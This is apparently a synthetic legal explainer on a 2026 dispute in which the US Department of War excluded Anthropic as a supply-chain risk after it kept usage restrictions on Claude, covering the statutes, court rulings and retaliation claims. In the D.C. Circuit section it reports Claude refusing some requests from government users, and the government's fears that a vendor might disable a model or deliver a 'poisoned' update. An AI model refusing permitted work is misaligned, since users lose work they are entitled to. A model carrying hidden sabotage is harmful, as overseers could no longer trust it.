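# Legal protection for companies that refuse government demands about AI

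## What it means for an AI company to refuse the government, and the 2026 Anthropic dispute

When a US government agency buys access to an artificial-intelligence model, the company that built the model usually attaches conditions, some of which forbid particular uses. If the agency wants a condition removed and the company refuses, the agency can buy from someone else. It can also go further by excluding the company from federal supply chains, telling other firms to stop dealing with it, or ordering it to comply. US law limits all of these responses, but the limits are scattered across procurement statutes, the Constitution and individual contracts. Congress has passed no statute that specifically protects an AI company's refusal.

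A dispute in 2026 tested those scattered limits. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, demanded that the AI developer Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the government excluded it, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Four ways to refuse

"Refusal" covers several different acts, and a company's legal position depends a lot on which one it commits.

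The simplest way to refuse the government is not to sell to it, since no company has to bid for a government contract unless a compulsory order requires it. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at first stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

A company can instead sell its model with usage restrictions, contract terms that forbid certain uses, as Anthropic did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a military usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly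 see what the Department did with the model.

A company that receives a binding legal order has to obey it or persuade a court to set it aside. In 2016, for example, Apple asked a federal court to throw out an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

Finally, a company can withdraw a service that the customer already uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company did this to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and lost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic has not withdrawn service from the US government, and Amodei promised in the same statement an orderly handover if the Department chose another supplier. OpenAI says that, like any contracting party, it could terminate its military contract if the government broke the terms. Military customers fear withdrawal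 more than any other kind of refusal because it might come in the middle of an operation. Much of the 2026 dispute was about whether a company's insistence on usage restrictions shows that it might one day withdraw its service.

### Buyer and sovereign

A government can deal with a company as a buyer or as a sovereign. As a buyer, it can ask for whatever it likes, and a company that refuses usually loses the sale. As a sovereign, it can issue commands that bind the company whether or not the company ever wanted its business.

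In June 2026, the government dealt with Anthropic as a regulator rather than a customer, so Anthropic could not refuse by declining a sale. The Commerce Department required it to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and restored them after the Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

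Most of the legal rules depend on whether the government is acting as a buyer or as a sovereign. A buyer has wide discretion, which Anthropic never disputed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and lists the ordinary tools it has for doing so. These include termination for convenience, which lets an agency end a contract that the contractor has not broken by paying limited costs, and, for extreme cases, debarment, a formal and time-limited bar on federal contracts. When the government issues a command as a sovereign, it needs legal authority, usually from a statute, and the company can challenge the command for exceeding that authority. The Constitution binds the government in both roles, though courts tend to give it more leeway when it is buying.

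The hard cases are measures that start as a purchasing decision but go further. The Department is acting more or less as a buyer when it refuses to run a product on its own networks. But if it tells every military supplier to stop doing any business with the product's maker, including business unrelated to the military, it is governing other people's contracts. The Secretary announced such an order, which is a secondary boycott, in February 2026.

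### What would make a demand unreasonable

People on both sides of the dispute called the other side's position unreasonable, and the word can mean at least three things.

A government demand may be illegal, such as a demand to help with searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Department's demand was not illegal on its face, because it asked for an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the vendor's own policy. In practice, however, the Department first decides what is lawful, and a vendor that cannot see how the Department uses its model has no basis for objecting.

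A government may also lawfully demand something the product cannot do reliably. Unreliability was Anthropic's main reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, which the Department's own directive defines as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to improve their reliability, but the Department had not accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Department is not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such a weapon, so the argument concerned a future use.

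A demand may also be lawful and within the product's abilities but still objectionable to the company. Mass domestic surveillance is the closest example. Federal agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI makes it possible to combine those records into a picture of any person's life. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic's objection was partly about reliability too, because it also warned the Department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

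US law has no general test for whether a government demand is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the Department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability, and US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to the Secretary that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons. So a judge in a case like Anthropic's rules on whether the government's response fits a particular statute or constitutional clause, not on whether the company was right to refuse, and the quality of the company's reasons may hardly matter. The appeals judges who ruled against Anthropic said they had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, but held that the statute depended on what Anthropic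 does, not on why it does it.

### From classified work to exclusion

Neither side contests most of the history. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and made awards of the same size to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons applied throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department had identified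 no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025 (September, by Anthropic's account), when Anthropic and the Department were discussing a deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's in-house AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would also cover the Department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

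Press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service in April 2026 gave a competing explanation for the Department's demand. They said that US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the Department asked for the broader term because an inquiry from Anthropic about the Department's use of Claude had raised concern. If the inquiry was about the January operation, it cannot explain the original demand, which came months earlier. But the Department later cited a similar incident among its grounds for excluding the company, so the inquiry probably hardened attitudes.

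From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Their negotiation concerned one platform, but on 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used a memorandum on AI strategy to instruct officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. Amodei made his case publicly in a long essay that month, which called for firm limits on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in a February interview with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

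The two men met on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. They are not strictly incompatible, because a buyer can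 need a product and distrust its maker, but it is odd to propose relying on compelled supply from a company one suspects of sabotage.

The next day the Pentagon began asking major defence contractors how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Lawmakers meanwhile urged the Pentagon to postpone the deadline. On 26 February Amodei answered publicly for Anthropic. The company accepted that the Department, not private firms, makes military decisions, and it had never objected to a particular operation, but it could not "in good conscience" agree to the two uses. A senior Pentagon official then called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" on social media, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

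Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of arrogance, betrayal and "corporate virtue-signaling". He also announced the secondary boycott, under which no firm that does business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately. Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

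On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Later that day Anthropic received formal notice of two supply-chain designations, both dated 3 March. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which lets the Secretary exclude a source from military national security systems because an adversary might subvert those systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agency heads exclude risky information technology. Both were narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department, which left most of Anthropic's customers unaffected.

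### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the two posts. The text OpenAI published lets the Department use its models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI still says it has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions like "social credit".

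The contract language supports these red lines unevenly. Its weapons clause bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. That adds little to existing policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's approval of each strike. OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the product. It runs its models only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, keeps control of its own safety software, and keeps its security-cleared staff involved. The surveillance language is stronger. A clause added on 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had singled out as legal but wrong. However, it covers only "deliberate" monitoring, and The Decoder judged that the "all lawful" wording leaves the Pentagon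 plenty of room. OpenAI also said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

Much less is public about the other two companies, Google and xAI. xAI made a deal in February to put its Grok model on classified systems. On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which by then included xAI), for "lawful operational use". The Department had disclosed nothing more about the terms by July, when Warren asked for the full contracts and asked whether any of the eight had received narrower language than the Department offered Anthropic. Without an answer, it is impossible to say whether Google or xAI kept any restrictions.

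### What each side argued

The government's case starts with Hegseth's view that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations that belongs to the elected commander-in-chief. Thayer (2026) made the point more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Department in court. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool leaves its user unsure what will happen.

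Michael set out the Department's specific fears in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that an AI model is a black box and that a hostile vendor could disable it or alter its behaviour during a war. He faulted Anthropic for its insistence on terms stricter than the law, the "approval role" he said it had claimed in operational decisions, its hostility in the press, and its questioning of how the military had used Claude during active operations. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, accepted the core of this argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement over an overseas operation had left the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform.

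Anthropic replied that it could not do what the Department feared, because once a Claude model is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Department and its cloud providers also test every new model before they use it. The refused requests that the government cited in the California case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The questioning of an operation was a remark by one executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's leaders saying that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility,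 but an officer might hear it as a veto.

Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Department's terms and done its damage in secret, which is a good point about motive. The evidence about access is good too, as far as it goes, and by August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. Some doubt remains, because Anthropic accepts that it shapes a model's behaviour before delivery, and testing may not reveal every disposition that results from training. But the same is true of every AI vendor, and the Department had worked under the two disputed contract restrictions for more than a year. Anthropic's central complaint was in any case about the penalty. It agreed that the Department could stop buying Claude, but objected to being branded a national-security threat for refusing the Department's terms.

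On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Section 3252 designation and the secondary boycott, holding, among other things, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic's petition for rehearing by the full court was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

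## Excluding a company as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic's two cases had different outcomes largely because Congress had written two statutes, about eight years apart, that define "supply chain risk" differently. Both deal mainly with tampering, in which someone alters a chip, router or program before it reaches the agency that bought it, so that it leaks secrets or fails on command. Neither mentions a vendor that insists on contract terms, so the courts had to decide whether words written for tampering also cover a company that openly limits what its product may do.

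### Section 3252: national security systems

Congress passed section 3252, the older law, as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act, after a Senate report warned that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to counterfeit or malicious code. The Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August ruling.

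Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, only the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use this power. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials and make two written findings. One is that national security makes the exclusion necessary as a way to lower supply-chain risk. The other is that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The secretary must also notify congressional committees, summarise the risk assessment, and explain which less intrusive measures the Department considered and why it rejected them.

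The statute does not list any less intrusive measures. For an AI model, they might include extra testing, a contract clause about changes to the model, keeping the model out of the most sensitive systems, or not renewing the contract.

The power covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon, and information technology bought for inclusion in them. For these purchases, the secretary can exclude a supplier that fails a supply-chain qualification standard or whose bid scores badly on a supply-chain factor. The secretary can also stop a contractor from subcontracting with a particular supplier. Only this last power restricts companies other than the supplier, and it applies only to subcontracts under the contract in question.

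Government lawyers accepted in court in March that this requires little of contractors. They said the designation would not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley. A defence contractor could keep using Claude for commercial work and for work for other federal agencies. It could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Department might object to that last use, but would need some other authority to forbid it.

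Section 3252 has no special route for appeals, so a designated company sues in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. However, a secretary who finds that disclosure would be too dangerous may withhold the grounds for an exclusion, and no federal court may then review action taken "under such authority". It is unclear whether this bars review of the exclusion itself or only of the decision to withhold the grounds. The question mattered little in Anthropic's case because the government filed its whole record publicly, but a future secretary might well withhold the grounds to try to block review.

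### Section 4713: almost any information technology

Congress enacted Section 4713 in 2018 and gave the power to the head of every executive agency. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out a longer procedure than Section 3252 does:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend that a significant supply-chain risk exists.
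2. The agency tells the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The agency can postpone this step by declaring an urgent national security interest, as the Department did with Anthropic.
3. The agency head consults the chief information security officer and makes written findings. They include the same two as in Section 3252, on necessity and less intrusive measures, and a statement of which procurements the exclusion covers.
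4. The agency notifies Congress and discusses the alternatives it considered.

The agency head has to review each determination every year and cannot exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. The power expires at the end of 2033.

On paper, Section 4713 gives a company more protection, but it also covers far more. A "covered article" can be any information technology, including cloud services, or any hardware, software or service with "embedded or incidental" information technology. Few modern products seem to fall outside this definition. An agency head can also declare that a supplier is not a "responsible source", meaning that it is not fit to receive contracts.

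Section 4713 also requires more of contractors than Section 3252 does. The Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and barred contractors from using those products in the Department's work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the ban applies to a contractor through a standard clause in its contract, a contract modification, or a request to certify that it does not use Claude. The standard clause forbids a contractor to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Section 4713 therefore probably bars a contractor's programmers from using Claude to write military software, which Section 3252 allows.

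The scope of this ban is unclear. A contractor may use a tool that contains Claude for human resources or accounting, which indirectly support all its contracts. National Law Review expects that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question. If enough of them do, the designation will have some of the effect of a secondary boycott, even though no one ordered one. However, the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the exclusion does not formally extend to other agencies.

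A company cannot challenge a Section 4713 exclusion in an ordinary trial court. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review procedures* give it 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction subject only to Supreme Court review, and rule out nearly every other form of review. Because of this restriction, Anthropic had to litigate one dispute in two courts. In the D.C. Circuit, the government files a record of the information that the deciding official relied on.

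### The two definitions

Both statutes define a supply-chain risk as a risk that someone will do something to a product that impairs it, but they differ on who must act and which acts count.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
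| Target | A national security system | Nearly any information technology, or information on it |
| Effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |

The words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy, but "any person" includes everyone. "Manipulate" can describe a spy tampering with a circuit board or an engineer adjusting a dial. Most of the legal argument in the D.C. Circuit was about which sense of "manipulate" Congress meant.

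### Why the Section 3252 designation failed

Judge Rita Lin wrote the California ruling. Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, had argued in his memorandum that the company was seeking an "operational veto" through its contract terms, and that this met the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252. Lin disagreed because she read the definition as covering covert acts and hacks. But Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over months of negotiation.

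The government's fallback argument was that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no evidence that stubborn bargaining would lead to sabotage, even giving the Department as much deference as the law allows. She reasoned that if distrust were enough, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant, and the statutory requirement that a designation be "necessary" would mean nothing. The Department would also be able to avoid the rules that normally protect contractors from exclusion.

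The technical evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model also counted against the government. It came mainly from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed model does not change on its own, although Michael had warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one and offer that as a complete replacement.

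The Department decides when a replacement goes into use. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests before that point, which use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's behaviour with baselines and human answers. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does.

The government changed its theory as this evidence came in. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he filed a second declaration that left this out and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" future version. Lin replied that many defence technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed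 only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

Hegseth had signed statements that no "less intrusive measures" were available, but this finding failed because Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the record. Hegseth's six notices to congressional committees were identical, and none included the explanation that the statute requires. The obvious alternative was to end the use of Claude through ordinary procurement, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

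The Department answered that ordinary procurement measures would not prevent Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. This argument was stronger than Lin's ruling suggests. The regulation Lin cited restricts subcontracts only with firms that an agency has debarred, suspended or proposed for debarment, or that are voluntarily excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. Still, Michael had not mentioned subcontracting in his memorandum, and a court reviews the reasons an agency had at the time, so its lawyers cannot add better ones later.

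The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, did it himself while negotiating with the company. He said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation in 2025, but Lin answered that no one had amended the regulation.

This part of the victory may not help the next company much. Until 2024, the statute required an assessment by the intelligence under secretary and a joint recommendation from two other senior officials. Congress then removed both requirements in a single amendment, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Now only the Department's own regulation keeps the negotiator and the risk assessor apart, and the Department can change it.

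Lin also found the designation arbitrary because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and the formal designation followed a day later. Apart from a vendor's preliminary report that contained no evidence of the alleged risks, every document supporting the decision dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit. The government also kept working with Anthropic despite the alleged risk of sabotage. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the company's new model, Mythos, in April.

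The government asked Lin to return the designation to the Department for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. Courts had done this in some earlier cases where an agency made only procedural mistakes. Lin refused because the Department had misapplied the statute and had shown no harm from the five months in which her preliminary injunction had blocked the designation. She set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it would otherwise lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. The injunction does not stop the Department from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

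### The secondary boycott

The secondary boycott was the easiest part of the California case, because the government conceded that no statute allowed the order Hegseth had posted. Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of subcontracts on national security systems, but it does not let him stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customer emails. Section 4713 does not authorize the order either, because its subcontracting power is also limited to subcontracts under the government's own contract.

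The government's lawyers argued that because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to give such an order, the court should assume he had not meant it. On their account, his post was not a final agency decision, so Lin could not review it under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Lin pointed out that by this logic an agency could escape review by exceeding its authority far enough. Hegseth, who headed the Department, had said the order took effect immediately and had called the decision final, and the Department never withdrew the order. At a hearing in March, government counsel had declined to agree to an injunction against the boycott and said the Department "will take action as needed".

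She also thought that the order could do damage even if it was never formally enforced. The Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could punish a firm for dealing with Anthropic by quietly not hiring that firm again. Several law firms had already sent clients alerts suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A court can strike down the order, but a small supplier would find it very hard to prove that it lost its next contract because it had kept using Claude.

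### Training as manipulation

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas read the disputed verbs in their plainest dictionary sense. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes him defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition involves a motive. Under that reading, Anthropic meets the definition by designing Claude, through training, to decline some requests.

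The majority saw no conflict with the California ruling. According to the Associated Press, it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, because "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 suggest hostility, while the wording of Section 4713 does not. The two decisions can both be right, at least about what the statutes mean.

They are harder to reconcile on the facts. By then the government had dropped its claim about control after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the D.C. Circuit judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

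But the dispute was over two contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, not over training of that kind. The restrictions that the D.C. Circuit describes as built into Claude include a refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and the model's "constitution", a set of general principles about matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. The majority said that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might in future design Claude to refuse work that the Department considered authorised and necessary. Because the statute concerns risk, such a prediction can be enough, and the majority thought that national-security predictions deserve extra deference.

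It applied similar deference to less intrusive measures. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. A designation does the extra harm of branding the company a security threat. The majority gave three answers, according to National Law Review:

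- Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, so the brand had not obviously hurt it.
- If the Department had ended the contract in the usual way and given the same security reasons, the stigma would have been the same.
- The Secretary could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

The first answer is weak. When the government made the same point in California, Lin replied that Anthropic was doing well because her own injunction had suspended much of the government's campaign against it. The second is not much better, because an agency can end a contract for convenience without accusing anyone of anything. The third is a real reason. Tracing one model through many systems and subcontracts would take time, and the Department would have been relying on that model in the meantime. But an agency could say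 the same about almost any widely used product, and if a clean break is always acceptable, the requirement to consider milder measures does very little.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

CCIA reports that Henderson's dissent rested only on the meaning of the statute. Courts often read a catch-all phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson took it to mean other conduct of the same kind, which she described as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which was about "nefarious actors". Under her reading, a vendor that openly enforces a lawful contract term would fall outside the definition.

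She also pointed out that if enforcing a restriction is manipulation, as the majority reads the statute, then a contractor willing and able to enforce one that the Department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. That result is strange because the statute is about assessing risks.

Both sides have good textual arguments. In 2018 Congress could have copied the 2010 wording, but it dropped "adversary" and replaced "subvert" and "degrade" with "manipulate". Judges usually assume that such changes have a purpose. The new list also includes "extract data", which a company can do without malice.

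On the other hand, "any person" may only mean that a saboteur need not be foreign. The majority's reading also makes the word "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" almost redundant, because if innocent changes to a product count as manipulation, a vendor that introduced an unwanted function in good faith would be covered anyway. Henderson's reading makes no word redundant, though she has to treat "extract data" as implying something underhand.

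### A vendor that cuts off service for non-payment

National Law Review offers a useful hypothetical that does not involve AI. A firm leases planning software to the Department by subscription, and the contract says the software will stop working if the Department does not pay.

On the majority's reading, the firm is a supply-chain risk from the day the contract begins, because its control over whether the software operates counts as manipulation and its ability to refuse use of the software counts as denial. The firm's motive, which is to get paid, is irrelevant. According to National Law Review, a developer that can send out software updates would be in the same position.

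The majority could fairly reply that meeting the definition is only the first step. Officials must also find a significant risk, and the agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Here the Department could pay its bill instead, so a designation on these facts alone would probably fail.

However, no agency is likely to designate a vendor on these facts alone. The Department will be tempted to do so later, after a dispute over price or terms, when it can say that it no longer trusts the vendor to keep the software running. The Department said roughly this about Anthropic, and the majority accepted it. A vendor that expects this will bargain less hard, even if no Secretary ever mentions Section 4713.

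On Henderson's reading, the firm is safe from exclusion because it does only what it told the customer it would do. It would count as a supply-chain risk if it had hidden an off switch in the software.

Her reading works poorly in an intermediate case. Suppose the firm announces in the middle of an operation that it will switch the software off unless the Department pays double. The firm has deceived no one, so it probably falls outside her definition. Yet the operation would fail as surely as if a foreign agent had sabotaged it, and the Department would have to sue on the contract or use whatever powers it has to compel supply. The best practical argument for the majority is that a commander has little reason to care about the firm's state of mind.

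Even so, Henderson's seems the better reading of this statute. Congress was trying to protect buyers from hidden defects, which they can't guard against because they don't know about them. A buyer that knows about a cut-off clause can negotiate it away, keep a backup or buy from someone else. The majority's reading also covers far too many companies. OpenAI, with its cloud-only service and its own safety software, has more control over a working model than Anthropic ever had. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI would seem to be a supply-chain risk too, as would any developer that trains its models to refuse anything. If nearly every AI company meets the definition, in practice the Secretary chooses which of them to exclude, and courts will mostly defer to his reasons.

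### Where the appeals stand

The Section 4713 designation is in force. According to Wiley, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on 8 April but heard the case quickly because it accepted that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full court, to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists four objections in the petition. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that the Secretary bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due-process decisions, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

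Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept, given how many contractors could meet the majority's definition.

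By 20 November, the court had not announced whether the full court would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

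In California, the government appealed Lin's 26 March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Her August ruling replaced that injunction with a permanent one, and the government would normally need to file a new appeal within 60 days of the final judgment. A second National Law Review article, from October, reported no further action after the permanent injunction. The government has little practical reason to hurry, because the Section 4713 designation already keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and out of contractors' work for the Department.

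## Protection against punishment for speaking out

Anthropic's other main argument in both courts was that the government had punished it for its opinions. The First Amendment forbids this even when an official is using a valid statutory power, so a company that proves retaliation can win regardless of how Congress defined a supply-chain risk. Lin accepted the argument in August, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it in September.

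The speech claim also let Lin rule on measures that Section 3252 doesn't cover. She held that President Trump's order to every federal agency was unlawful retaliation, along with Hegseth's post and the formal designation, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

### What the company has to prove

In the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind Lin, a company that claims retaliation must prove that:

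1. it engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects;
2. the government's action would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing; and
3. the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's decision.

If the company proves all this, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing, not merely that it could have, even if the company had not spoken.

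This last step comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had phoned a radio station about a staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court did not want the call to give him job security he would otherwise lack, so it let the board argue that it would not have rehired him even without the call. An AI company that rejects the government's terms usually explains why, so officials can nearly always say they were reacting to the rejection rather than the explanation.

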